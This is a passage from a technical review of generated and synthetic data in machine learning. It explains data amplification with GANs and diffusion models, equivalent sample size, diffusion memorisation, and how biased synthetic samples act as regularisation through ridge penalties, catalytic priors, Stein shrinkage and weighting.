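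The inequality limits the information in the data, but most methods extract only part of it. *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the difference is large. It uses 1,000 draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1 to estimate the probability that a new draw falls between 0 and 0.5.

One can estimate the probability by counting how many of the n draws fall in this interval, which gives a variance of about 0.155/n. One can also assume that the data come from a Gaussian of width 1, estimate only its mean, and read the probability off the fitted curve. A small error in the mean hardly changes this probability, so the variance is only 0.0022/n. The curve fitted to 1,000 draws is therefore as accurate as a count of about 70,000 real draws. Someone who can only count could get the same benefit by counting a very large number of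 samples from the fitted curve.

The 1,000 draws and the assumption about their shape already contained the better answer, so the inequality still holds. The size of the gain depends on the question. For the probability of a draw above zero, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.6 instead of 70. The gain also depends on the assumption being right. If the true width were 1.2, the fitted curve would put the probability of landing between 0 and 0.5 at 0.19, when the true value is 0.16. Even if the curve were fitted to a million draws, its estimate would be only about as accurate as one from 150 real draws.

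Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) also argue in *Sample Amplification*, for downstream algorithms in general, that extra samples add no new information but can make the existing information easier to use. Their example is estimating the variance of the label noise in a linear regression with n examples and d input variables. The usual method divides the sum of squared residuals, the gaps between the labels and the fitted values, by n − d. They drew inputs for two extra examples, labelled them using the fitted model plus a little noise, and applied the usual method to the enlarged set, which reduced the expected squared error of the variance estimate.

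The two new points lie almost exactly on the fitted model, so they leave the sum of squares nearly unchanged while raising the divisor to n − d + 2. For Gaussian noise, that happens to be the divisor that minimises the expected squared error of the variance estimate. A statistician who knew this could have changed the divisor directly, without generating any points.

### The GANplification experiment

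A neural network makes much weaker assumptions than a formula with one unknown number. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, tested whether these assumptions are strong enough to produce a gain. They drew 100 points from a density with two equal Gaussian peaks of width 1, centred at −4 and 4.

They measured how well a set of points represents this density by dividing the line into intervals of equal true probability, computing the share of points in each interval, and averaging the squared differences from the correct share. With ten intervals, the correct share is 0.1, and 100 real points have an expected error of 0.0009, so the share in a typical interval is off by 0.03. This error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of real points, so we can describe the quality of any other estimate by the number of real points that would have the same error.

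As a benchmark, Butter and colleagues fitted the correct formula to the same 100 points, which left five numbers to estimate: the two means, the two widths and the relative height of the peaks. The fitted curve was as accurate as about 300 real points with ten intervals, 500 with 20 and almost 1,000 with 50. The advantage grows with the number of intervals because raw counts become less accurate as each interval holds fewer points. With 50 intervals, each contains only two of the 100 points on average, whereas the height of the fitted curve in any interval depends on points from the whole peak.

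They then trained a GAN on the 100 points. Its design did not refer to Gaussians, but the training included several regularisers, among them dropout, a gradient penalty and random noise of up to 0.1 added to the training points. As they drew more samples from the trained generator, the error fell, then levelled off between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. With 10,000 generated points, the error matched that of 150 to 500 real ones, depending on the number of intervals. This was fairly close to the result of the fit with the correct formula, though it took at least 20 generated points to match each real one.

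The results were similar in more dimensions. For 100 points scattered around a ring, the generated samples were equivalent to about four times the training data when judged by distance from the centre, less than twice when judged by angle, and slightly more than three times when judged over a grid of 49 cells. The density is the same at every angle, but the network received x and y coordinates and had to learn this symmetry from the 100 points. A network with the symmetry built in would presumably have done better.

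For 500 points near a spherical shell in five dimensions, the factor was almost four with 243 cells. With 7,776 cells it rose to about 25, but this took more than 100,000 samples. The second factor is so high largely because the real data is a weak baseline, since 500 points must leave at least 7,276 of those cells empty.

### Equivalent sample size

Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, turn this way of measuring into a general definition. The error of a generated set has two parts. The statistical error comes from drawing a finite number of samples, m, and shrinks towards zero as m grows. The model error comes from the mismatch between the generator's distribution and the true one, and drawing more samples does not remove it. The equivalent sample size, n_equiv, is the number of real examples whose statistical error equals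 the generator's model error. Dividing n_equiv by n gives the amplification factor, and a factor above 1 means amplification.

For squared errors that fall as 1/n, such as the one in the GAN experiment, the two parts add up, and m generated samples are worth

1 / (1/m + 1/n_equiv)

real ones. Take the least favourable result for the two-peaked density, an equivalent sample size of 150 from 100 training points. By this formula, 100 generated points are worth 60 real ones, 300 are worth 100, and 10,000 are worth 148. The first 300 samples therefore only make up for the generator's own error. Nor can one add the 150 to the original 100 to get 250, because the generator's errors come from the same 100 points.

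### Amplification in particle physics

Physicists care about these numbers because simulating a particle collision in detail is slow, while sampling from a trained network is fast. In *Calomplification*, Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (2022) trained a combined VAE and GAN on 1,000 simulated images of particle showers, each set off by a photon in a detector. They then generated a million images with the network and compared them with 218,000 other simulated showers, which stood in for the true distribution.

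At coarse resolution, the generated showers were no better than the 1,000 training showers. For example, they did not improve the estimate of an average. At fine resolution, they were as useful as up to 50,000 simulated showers for quantities such as the total energy, and more than 10,000 for the position of the shower's centre. A KDE fitted to the same 1,000 showers, with its bandwidth chosen by cross-validation, matched the network only with two to four bins. At finer resolution, the network's assumptions worked clearly better than plain Gaussian smoothing.

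In all these tests the researchers knew the true distribution or had a large reserve of data to stand in for it, but someone who needs more data has neither. Bahl and colleagues therefore developed two ways of estimating the amplification factor from the training set alone. The first measures how much the generator's predictions for a chosen region vary across several trained networks, and uses this variation as the model error. The second trains a classifier to separate generated from training examples, then tests whether its scores differ more between the two sets than chance would explain.

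On points around a two-dimensional ring, the first method gave an amplification factor of about 7 for most of the ring, reasonably close to the true value. In four dimensions it gave 2.8 when the true factor was 1.3. In the sparse outer tail, it correctly predicted a factor below 1. The second method gave a factor of 22 for 1,000 points in two dimensions when the researchers compared only distances from the centre. When they used the classifier's scores, which are sensitive to any kind of difference, they found no amplification.

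Realistic data showed the same split. Bahl and colleagues trained three modern generators on about 500,000 simulated collisions that produce top-quark pairs. On all the data, the factor measured with the classifier was about 0.1 for the two networks that respect the symmetries of special relativity and 0.01 for an ordinary transformer. In a sparsely populated range of high energies, the best network's factor was about 2. For a more complicated process with 200,000 training events, the estimates for the same range were between 5 and 10, but there was no large test set to check them against.

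So the same samples can be better than the training set for one purpose and far worse for another. This may be why generated images can improve a model trained on them even when a classifier can easily recognise them as generated. For augmentation, the relevant amplification factor is the one for the features that the downstream model uses, and none of these physics experiments measured it.

Diefenbacher and colleagues add several limits. A generator cannot learn a feature too fine for its training data to show, such as the narrow band in the toy problem that blurring erased. They therefore consider amplification reasonable for well-understood simulations but not for experimental measurements, which may contain features nobody has anticipated. A distribution may also be too complex for a given network, so that the equivalent sample size stops growing with n. If it stops at 5,000, a generator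 trained on 1,000 examples can reach an amplification factor of 5, but one trained on 10,000 can reach only 0.5. Finally, a generator adds nothing if the downstream method already makes the right assumption. For example, someone who knows that the data follow a parabola can fit one directly to the real points, and training a generator on them first would not improve the fit.

### The sceptics' case

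Butter and colleagues describe the intuitive view that a network can usefully generate only as many events as its training set contains, because it adds no knowledge of physics. Watts and Crow (2024), in *An information theoretic limit to data amplification*, accept that it can usefully generate more, but argue that the number of extra samples is limited and that they never show finer detail than the training set did.

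Their argument concerns histograms. In the simplest case, n points support about √n bins, and with more bins than this the counts are mostly noise. At the other extreme, a histogram of m points needs at least about m^(1/3) bins to show the shape of a typical smooth distribution. If the generated points have to make do with the √n bins that the training set supports, the two conditions meet when m^(1/3) = √n, or

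m = n^1.5.

This allows 1,000 generated points from 100 real ones and about 31,600 from 1,000. The error of the GAN in Butter and colleagues' experiment did level off at around 1,000 samples with ten intervals, though it took up to 10,000 with other numbers of intervals. Watts and Crow also advise against amplifying data more than once. When they expanded 500 points to 2,000 and used the result to generate more, the quality declined sooner than when they started from 2,000 real points.

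The limit is more a rule of thumb than a law, because it depends on conventions about what makes a good histogram. A generator with strong enough built-in assumptions can exceed it, as in the example where a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 draws was as accurate as 70,000 draws. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore describe it as a bound for generators without such assumptions.

Another experiment by Watts and Crow gives the sceptics more support. They expanded 2,000 points from a skewed distribution to 90,000 by making 45 copies of each and scattering the copies at random within its histogram bin. To reduce errors in the long tail, they first transformed the data to a symmetric bell shape, then reversed the transformation afterwards. A curve drawn through the result looked right. But the random errors in the bin counts were about √45, or 6.7, times larger than in a real set of 90,000, because all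 45 copies of a point share its error. A standard test of fit gave 5.4 instead of the expected value of about 1. As with the coin, anyone who treats such samples as independent real data will be overconfident.

### Passing for a larger data set

Axelrod and colleagues ask how far one can enlarge a data set without learning the distribution at all. In their game, an amplifier receives n real examples and must return a larger set of m. A judge who knows the true distribution exactly, but has not seen the n examples, then accepts or rejects the set. The judge must accept a set of m genuine draws at least three times in four. Amplification from n to m is possible if some procedure gets its sets accepted at least two times in three, for every true distribution and every judge.

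Suppose the examples are drawn from 10,000 equally likely items, and the amplifier has no list of them. 500 real draws will contain about 12.5 pairs of repeated items on average, give or take 3.5. The amplifier can therefore copy one or two items and shuffle the set, and the judge will not detect the extra repeats. With only 20 real draws, a repeat would almost never occur by chance, so the judge would detect a copy.

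More generally, for any distribution over at most k items, one can add n/√k examples to n draws, up to a constant factor, which is 5 for the 500 draws above. Learning the distribution itself would take on the order of k draws. For a Gaussian in d dimensions with a known shape and an unknown mean, one can add about n/√d examples, while learning the distribution would take on the order of d draws. Axelrod and colleagues proved that no procedure can add more examples than this by more than a constant factor. With few examples in many dimensions, the amplifier must also shift the original Gaussian points slightly, because otherwise the judge can detect that the new points were built around the average of the originals.

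They point out that the game resembles data augmentation, where the training algorithm receives real and generated examples together and usually does not distinguish between them. If the judge could also inspect the original examples, the game would become as hard as learning the distribution. The theorem is unlikely to explain the gains seen in practice, though, because it allows far fewer extra examples than the four or eight per real image that experimenters have added, and because a classifier learns nothing new from a procedure that copies items.

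### A perfectly trained diffusion model

Since the benefit has to come from a generator's assumptions, it helps to know what a diffusion model would do without any. In training, the program adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a training image, and the network learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Under squared loss, the best estimate is kernel regression again, with whole images in place of labels:

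D(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K((x − yᵢ)/σ) / Σⱼ K((x − yⱼ)/σ),

where x is the noisy image, the yᵢ are the training images and K is the Gaussian kernel. (Most diffusion models also shrink the images slightly as they add noise, which the formula ignores.)

Suppose the training set consists of just two numbers, −1 and 1, and the noisy value is 0.3. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, the best estimate of the clean value is 0.83, an average of the two numbers weighted towards 1. With σ = 0.2, it is 0.999999. As sampling proceeds and the noise level falls, the estimate approaches a single training example and the sample moves towards it.

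The score, which sets the direction of each sampling step, is (D(x) − x)/σ². This is exactly the slope of the log density of a KDE with bandwidth σ, so the samples follow that KDE at every stage. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, proved that if sampling stops a little early, as is standard practice, the output is a Gaussian KDE centred on the training points, to within any chosen tolerance, and that sampling until no noise remains reproduces the training set itself. In one experiment they stopped where, by their formulas, each sample is a training point shrunk by 1 per cent with noise of standard deviation 0.14 added. With CIFAR-10, the samples were blurred copies of the training images.

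A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore have the same effect as adding equal noise in every direction, but would take more computation. Its samples could help a downstream model only as much as noise injection does. Any further benefit must arise because the network doesn't reach that minimum, due to its architecture, its limited size or an early end to training.

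### Dense and sparse regions

Real diffusion models often produce a mixture of copies and new images. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) uses the link with KDEs to predict which training images a model will copy. In a KDE, the bumps around neighbouring points merge into a smooth surface where data are dense, but an isolated point keeps its own peak.

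Let n be the number of training examples and p the probability that a new example falls within the kernel's radius of a given place. If n × p is well above 1, there will be training points nearby and the kernel density estimate (KDE) is smooth. If it is well below 1, there are probably none. The change between these two cases is provably sharp in the limit of very many dimensions. With 1,000 training examples, the chance of finding no neighbour is 90 per cent when p is 0.0001, and less than one in 20,000 when p is 0.01.

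Researchers tested the idea by training diffusion models on CIFAR-10 subsets of various sizes, starting with 1,000 images. For each training image, they measured the distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The models copied isolated images more often than images with close neighbours. Copying became rarer as the training set grew, starting in the dense regions. Held-out real images showed almost no such pattern, so the geometry of the data alone cannot explain it.

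Copying also varied by class. The models copied trucks and cars more often than aeroplanes and ships, whose pictures look more alike, probably because of their blue backgrounds. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the models copied people wearing hats more often than people without.

The observed change was gradual instead of sharp, and the theory measures distance between raw pixels, which may not be how a trained network compares images. A few thousand photographs also seem unlikely to be dense enough for an ordinary KDE in 3,072 dimensions to become smooth. The theory therefore seems more reliable for predicting which images a model copies than how many training images it needs to stop copying. This pattern is a problem for augmentation because the generator is most likely to copy unusual examples, which are where a small training set most needs variety.

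### Locality as a source of new images

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) identify two assumptions that prevent a diffusion model from learning the perfect score. Both come from convolutional networks, which process an image by applying the same small filters everywhere. The first is locality, meaning the output at a pixel depends only on a window around that pixel. The second is equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

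They worked out the best possible estimate under these restrictions. It has the same form as D(x), but averages over small patches of the training images instead of whole images. It therefore pulls each pixel's surroundings towards some patch from the training set. Distant parts of the picture can end up matching patches from different images and, because of equivariance, from different positions. The result is a mosaic in which every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble.

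Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one entirely black and one entirely white. A perfectly trained model could produce only these two. A model with a three-by-three pixel window can produce any black and white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size.

Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with trained convolutional networks by starting both from the same random noise. They adjusted only the size of the window, which shrinks during sampling. On four standard image collections, the formula typically accounted for about 90 per cent or more of the variation in the network's output, image by image. It also predicted some of the network's mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Near the end of sampling, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the picture forms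 regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image. For one such model trained on CIFAR-10, the formula accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, compared with 48 per cent for the perfect score. Locality is therefore only part of the explanation for these models. Their images usually show more coherent objects than the mosaics do.

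This doesn't violate any inequality either, because every patch comes from the training set. The generator adds the assumption that one can recombine local details from different images and positions. This is often true of photographs, and even a flawed sample, such as a pair of trousers with three legs, may still be a useful example of trousers.

Kamb and Ganguli did not train a downstream model on the images, but their theory suggests which models should benefit. A convolutional classifier already has locality and equivariance built in, so training on mosaics should help it little. A vision transformer has much less built in, so it could gain more. This fits Kua and Song's results on CIFAR-10, where the transformer improved and the convolutional network did not, though longer training may have contributed.

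## Why can samples from the wrong distribution lower the error?

Samples from the wrong distribution pull a model towards the wrong answer, but they also make it vary less from one training set to another. If the variance falls by more than the squared bias grows, the error on real data goes down. In the simplest cases, adding samples is exactly equivalent to adding a regularisation penalty.

### Made-up data points

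The ten examples from before, with Σx² = 10 and Σxy = 20, give a line through the origin a slope of 2. Adding one made-up example with x = √2.5 and y = 0 raises Σx² to 12.5 and leaves Σxy at 20, so the slope falls to 1.6. For a slope b, the new point adds (0 − b√2.5)² = 2.5b² to the squared loss, which is a ridge penalty with λ = 2.5. One false example therefore has the same effect as adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to all ten inputs. In the general version, given by Polson and Sokolov (2026) in *Synthetic Priors*, ridge regression with p inputs is ordinary least squares with p extra points, each with √λ in a different coordinate, zeros in the others and a label of zero.

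The made-up label need not be zero. If the point lies on a line with slope c, the penalty becomes 2.5(b − c)², which pulls the slope towards c. Suppose that the true slope is 2 and the real labels have random errors with a variance of 4. The expected squared error of the fitted slope is then

0.256 + 0.04(c − 2)²,

compared with 0.4 for the real data alone. The first term is the variance. It doesn't depend on c, because the made-up point stays the same however the errors in the real labels turn out. A point on a line with slope 3 is badly wrong, yet it lowers the error to 0.296, and so does any c between about 0.1 and 3.9 to some extent.

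Bayesian statisticians have long used made-up data in this way. They start from a prior distribution, which describes what they believe before seeing the data. Polson and Sokolov credit the statistician I. J. Good with the 1950 principle that a prior should correspond to a set of imaginary observations. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, a prior equivalent to ten imaginary flips, five of them heads, changes the estimate from 0.7 to 12/20 = 0.6. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the imaginary flips reduce the expected squared error from 0.024 to 0.0085. If the true chance is 0.9, they increase the error from 0.009 to 0.042.

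### A simpler model as the generator

Imaginary data can come from an expert, who adds outside knowledge, or from a simpler model fitted to the observed data. *Catalytic prior distributions with application to generalized linear models* (Huang, Stein and colleagues, 2020) developed the second approach, which is a form of closed-set augmentation.

The idea arose when statisticians had to translate the US census's industry and occupation codes of 1970 into those of 1980. One old code could correspond to as many as 60 new ones. They used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a label from a weighted sum of the inputs, but for some codes they had fewer than ten examples. With so few, the inputs often separate the two labels perfectly. Making the weights larger then always improves the fit, so their estimates grow without limit.

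The statisticians added a small amount of synthetic data at each of the 2,304 possible combinations of characteristics, such as age and sex, with the two labels in the same proportions as in the real sample. This assumes that the characteristics have no effect on the label, which is almost certainly false. But the coefficients stayed finite because both labels now occurred at every combination.

The general method has four steps:

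1. Fit a simple model to the real data, such as one that predicts the same probability for everyone.
2. Create M synthetic inputs by drawing each coordinate separately from its observed values.
3. Label them using the simple model.
4. Fit the full model to both sets, giving each synthetic example a weight of τ/M.

The synthetic data have a total weight of τ however many samples are drawn, so their share of the loss is w = τ/(n + τ). *Catalytic Priors* (2022) recommends setting τ to the number of coefficients as a simple default. With 30 real examples and 17 coefficients, this default gives w = 0.36. In linear regression, the method amounts to a ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards those of the simple model instead of zero.

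Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data of this size, with 400 synthetic examples from a model that ignored the inputs. The table shows how far the predicted probabilities were from the true ones, averaged over 1,600 simulations in which half the inputs affected the label. The Cauchy prior is a standard regulariser for logistic regression.

| Error rate of the ideal classifier | No regularisation | Cauchy prior | Synthetic data, tuned τ |
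|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.048 | 1.749 | 1.661 |
| 20% | 1.107 | 0.771 | 0.648 |
| 30% | 0.748 | 0.438 | 0.287 |

The unregularised model is a weak baseline, because the labels were perfectly separable in more than 90 per cent of the data sets. The Cauchy prior is a fairer baseline, and using synthetic data gave better results than it did in all nine settings tested. Much of that advantage may come from choosing τ carefully. When Huang and colleagues put a prior on τ instead of tuning it, the figure in the middle row was 0.743, only slightly better than the Cauchy prior's 0.771. They say that in linear regression their method is at least as good as ridge regression, which needs no samples.

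*Regularization Using Synthetic Data for High-Dimensional Inference* (Li and Huang, 2024) shows that when M is very large, the synthetic examples become a penalty equal to τ times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the full model's predicted probabilities lie from the simple model's. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the error shrinks at the best possible rate as the number of real examples grows relative to the number of coefficients. So a poor simple model does not slow down learning, provided that the weight of its samples is limited. *Bayesian inference on Cox regression models using catalytic prior distributions* (2023) extends the method to survival times.

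### Pooling and weighting

*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) studies how much weight to give samples from the wrong distribution, starting with a problem that has an exact answer. Suppose we have n real points scattered around an unknown mean in p dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each coordinate, and m generated points with the same scatter around a different mean. Let B be the squared distance between the two means, and assume for now that the generated points are independent of the real ones.

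The average of the real points has an expected squared error of p/n. Pooling all the points and taking their average gives an error of

(m/(n + m))² B + p/(n + m).

The first term is the squared bias, which grows with m, and the second is the variance, which shrinks. With p = 10, n = 20 and B = 1, the real data alone give an error of 0.5. Adding 10 generated points lowers it to 0.11 + 0.33 = 0.44, but adding 200 raises it to 0.83 + 0.05 = 0.87. The error is lowest with about seven generated points, and with more than 20 it is higher than with the real data alone.

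The alternative is to choose the weight separately from the number of samples. If w is the weight on the average of the generated points and 1 − w the weight on the average of the real ones, the error is

w²(B + p/m) + (1 − w)² p/n.

Write R for p/n, the error of the real data alone, and S for B + p/m, the error of the generated data alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best w = R/(R + S), with error RS/(R + S).

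| Generated points | w when pooled | Error when pooled | Best w | Error at best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With 200 points and the best weight, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.23, but the generated points add a squared bias of 0.10. More generated points now always help, because adding them no longer reduces the influence of the real ones. As m grows without limit, the generated part of the loss approaches a fixed penalty of strength w. Shidani and colleagues also treat it as a penalty.

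Pooling does worst when generated data are plentiful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds the same for models retrained many times on a mixture of fresh and generated data. As generated samples increasingly outnumber fresh ones, the ratio of the error with the best weight to the error with pooling approaches zero.

### Stein's paradox

At the best weight, the error is RS/(R + S), which is smaller than R however large S is. Even if the squared distance B were 100, a weight of 0.005 on the generated points would lower the error from 0.5 to 0.4975. This seems absurd, since the generated points could be measurements of something unrelated.

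A small weight w reduces the variance roughly in proportion to w, while the squared bias grows only as w². A small enough step towards any fixed point therefore lowers the error, even if the point is badly chosen. But the best step size depends on B, and so on the true mean, which is the quantity being estimated. Jain and colleagues describe the best weight as the choice of an oracle that already knows the true mean.

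In the 1950s, Charles Stein discovered that in three or more dimensions the oracle is unnecessary. One can choose the size of the step from the data and still have a lower expected total error than the plain average, whatever the true mean. In the version he published with Willard James, one picks a point v in advance and moves the real average x̄ a fraction

(p − 2)/(n‖x̄ − v‖²)

of the way towards it. The step is large when the data lie close to v and small when they do not. In the example with p = 10, n = 20 and v at a squared distance of 1 from the true mean, the expected error is 0.38. The oracle achieves 0.33 and the plain average 0.5.

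The guarantee covers only the total error over all the coordinates, so the error in some of them can increase. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the method to predict baseball players' batting averages from their results early in the season. Moving each player's estimate towards the common average gives better predictions overall, but it can underrate an exceptional player.

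### Choosing the weight without an oracle

The weight does not have to be exact, because the error is a parabola in w and any weight between zero and twice the best value gives a lower error than the real data alone. With 200 generated points in the example, any weight below 0.65 is an improvement. But a bad guess about the generator can make the error much larger. If B were 10 instead of 1, the best weight would be 0.05, and a weight of 0.32 would give an error of about 1.3.

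For other models, Jain and colleagues replace the oracle with validation data. They train with several values of w, measure each model's error on real examples kept out of training, and choose the w with the lowest error. They prove that for ridge regression with many parameters, the chosen weight converges to the best one as the amount of data grows.

Validation leaves fewer real examples for training, which matters when data are scarce. If 5 of the 20 real points in the example go to validation, the lowest possible error with 200 generated points rises from 0.34 to 0.41. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out examples, avoids most of this increase. With closed-set augmentation, the generator must not train on the validation examples either, because that would make its samples look more useful than they are.

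### Experiments on text and images

Jain and colleagues tested weighting with surrogate data, their term for data from any source other than the target. In their text and image experiments, these were real data from other sources, not generated samples. They therefore added new information, so the results show how weighting behaves but not whether closed-set augmentation works.

The text task was to classify film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative, using film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as surrogate data. For images, the target was CIFAR-10 and the surrogate was CIFAR-100, which is similar in size but has different classes. The researchers labelled the CIFAR-100 images with a network trained on CIFAR-10, so a wolf might be labelled a dog.

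With IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes reviews, training on a well-weighted mixture consistently gave a lower test error than training on either source alone. At the best weight, adding surrogate data always reduced the error, whereas with simple pooling it sometimes increased the error. The image experiment is flawed evidence of regularisation because the network that labelled the surrogate images had trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the real training set was smaller than that, the surrogate labels could pass on information from extra real examples.

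The researchers also proposed a formula, or scaling law, for the error of a mixture. Let R(n) be the excess risk after training on n real examples alone, and S(m) the excess risk after training on m surrogate examples alone. Both are measured on real data, from the lowest error that unlimited real data would give. The law is

excess risk ≈ w²S(∞) + [w²(S(m) − S(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − w)²R(n)^(1/β)]^β,

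where β describes how fast learning from real data proceeds, with R(n) falling as n^(−β). When β = 1, this is the formula for estimating a mean. In the experiments β was lower, at 0.27 or 0.37 for the film reviews, depending on the model, and 0.40 for the images.

A low β makes surrogate data less valuable. For the CIFAR experiment, the fitted S(∞) was 0.199, so a network trained on unlimited surrogate images would still have an error rate about 20 percentage points above the best possible. Suppose a network trained only on the available real images is also 20 points above the best. With unlimited surrogate images, the law predicts an excess of about 16 points at the best weight, compared with 10 if β were 1.

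To use the law, one trains a few models on each source separately, fits the two curves, and uses them to estimate the best weight and the expected gain for any mixture. The predictions matched the measured errors well in most of the combinations tested. The law is an approximation, and Jain and colleagues point out that it differs from their exact theory for ridge regression.

Similarity to the real data is a poor guide to the value of surrogate data. With logistic regression, the fitted S(∞) was 0.148 for the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews but only 0.101 for the Goodreads book reviews, although these figures are extrapolations. Jain and colleagues proved that, for simple models with plentiful data, the bias depends to a first approximation only on how far the surrogate data pull the fitted parameters from their best values.

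In the most extreme test, a simulated regression with 500 inputs, the coefficients used to generate the surrogate labels were at right angles to the true ones. The surrogate data still reduced the error, but the model had almost no ridge penalty, so it was badly under-regularised. Both sets of coefficients had length 1, so the squared distance to the true coefficients was 2 from the surrogate ones and only 1 from zero. An ordinary ridge penalty, which pulls towards zero, should therefore have reduced the error more.

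### When the generator has seen the same data

All this assumes that the generated samples are independent of the real ones, which is false in closed-set augmentation. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) assumes independence for simplicity, and notes that one can enforce it by fitting the generator to one part of the data and training the classifier on the rest. But that leaves less real data for each.

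Without such a split, the result can change completely. In the earlier example of 20 real points in ten dimensions, the generator could instead draw its samples from a Gaussian centred on the average of those points, x̄. The expected squared distance of x̄ from the true mean is 0.5, so this generator is better than the earlier one, whose squared bias was 1. If its errors were independent of those in the real data, adding 200 samples with the best weight would reduce the error to 0.26.

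In fact they make it slightly worse. The generated points are centred on x̄, so any weighted average of the two sets is x̄ plus some extra noise. The error is

p/n + w² p/m,

which is 0.51 at the weight that would have been best under independence, and 0.54 with simple pooling. The generator has copied the error in x̄, so averaging cannot cancel it. A KDE is also centred on the average of the data, so its samples are equally useless for estimating a mean.

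Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi prove in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) that generated samples add no Fisher information, just as they add no mutual information. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. By a classical theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, it sets a minimum variance for every unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. Generated samples therefore cannot lower that minimum, as Huang, Harris and colleagues conclude in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026). In the example, the plain average already achieves the minimum of 0.5, so any improvement must come from bias.

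Suppose that the true mean has a squared length of 1 and the generator's centre is 2x̄/3 instead of x̄. An estimate based on unlimited samples from it has an error of

(1/3)² × 1 + (2/3)² × 0.5 = 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33.

This equals the best result with independent samples, although the generator was trained only on the 20 real points. If the real data stay in the training set, the generator has to shrink the mean more to have the same effect. With four generated points per real one and simple pooling, w is 0.8 and the ideal centre is about 0.58x̄, so the helpful generator is further from the data than the useless one.

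Multiplying x̄ by 2/3 would have the same effect without any generated samples. This shrinking lowers the error only if the true mean is close enough to zero. If the squared length of the true mean were 10, the same generator would raise the error from 0.5 to 1.33.

### Retraining a model on its own predictions

Regression behaves the same way. In the slope example, we can label the ten original inputs with the fitted line's predictions, then fit a new line to those labels. Without a penalty, the slope stays at 2 however often we repeat this. With a ridge penalty of 2.5, the first slope is 1.6, the next is 1.28, and each further round multiplies the slope by 0.8. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020) analyses this effect for a broad class of nonlinear models. Retraining a model on its own predictions strengthens the regularisation already present, and after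 enough rounds the solution collapses.

In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) studied the case where one model labels fresh inputs and a second model trains only on those labelled inputs. They proved that, for ridge regression with many parameters and almost every choice of the two penalties, the best weighted combination of the two models has a lower error than the first model alone. In one test, on a data set about blogs, the best combination did better than either model even though the fresh inputs were pure Gaussian noise.

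The best weight on the second model can be negative. If the true slope is 2 and the two models have slopes of 1.6 and 1.28, the ideal combination is 2.25 times the first minus 1.25 times the second. The difference between the two models shows the penalty's effect, and the negative weight reverses it. Dang and colleagues also show that the right weight cannot be found from unlabelled inputs and the first model's predictions. Finding it takes a small set of new, real, labelled examples, so part of the gain comes from the information in those examples.

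Generated labels can even be better than real ones. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, proved that a linear regression can learn more from another model's labels than from the same number of real labels, though its error does not fall at a faster rate as the data grow. According to *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), this kind of gain is possible in unpenalised linear regression only when there are more parameters than examples. The real data then do not fully determine the answer, so a helpful bias can make more difference. With more examples than parameters, no source of labels is better than the true function.

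### A bias that the downstream model lacks

Huang, Harris and their co-authors found that samples from a neural generator could give more accurate estimates than the data it was trained on. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion and used its samples to estimate how an energy difference in the molecule fluctuates over time. The estimates were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of direct simulation. More samples helped only up to a point, because the generator's error remained. The researchers attribute the gain to smoothing by the generator. But all four of their training runs used the same stretch of simulation, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary with a different stretch.

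Bias can also come from filtering the samples. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), discarding samples that a separate checker rejects reduces the variance but pulls the result towards the checker's errors. The filtered samples help only if the reduction in variance outweighs this added bias.

Whether a generator's bias is useful also depends on the downstream model. Suppose the downstream model already multiplies the average by 2/3, which is the best factor in the example. The generator that helped the plain average now shrinks the estimate too much. Adding an equal weight of its samples, centred on 2x̄/3, makes the total factor 5/9 and raises the error from 0.33 to 0.35.

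A more specific assumption can lower the error much more than shrinking every coordinate equally. Suppose that eight of the ten coordinates of the true mean are zero, and the generator is designed to set those eight to zero and copy x̄ in the other two. With w = 0.8 and unlimited samples, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.12. A downstream model that already ignores the eight coordinates has an error of 0.10 without any generated samples, so adding them would not improve it.

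A stronger assumption does more harm when it is false. If the squares of the eight coordinates of the true mean summed to 0.8 instead of zero, the same samples would raise the error from 0.5 to 0.63.

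## How much generated data does theory say to add?

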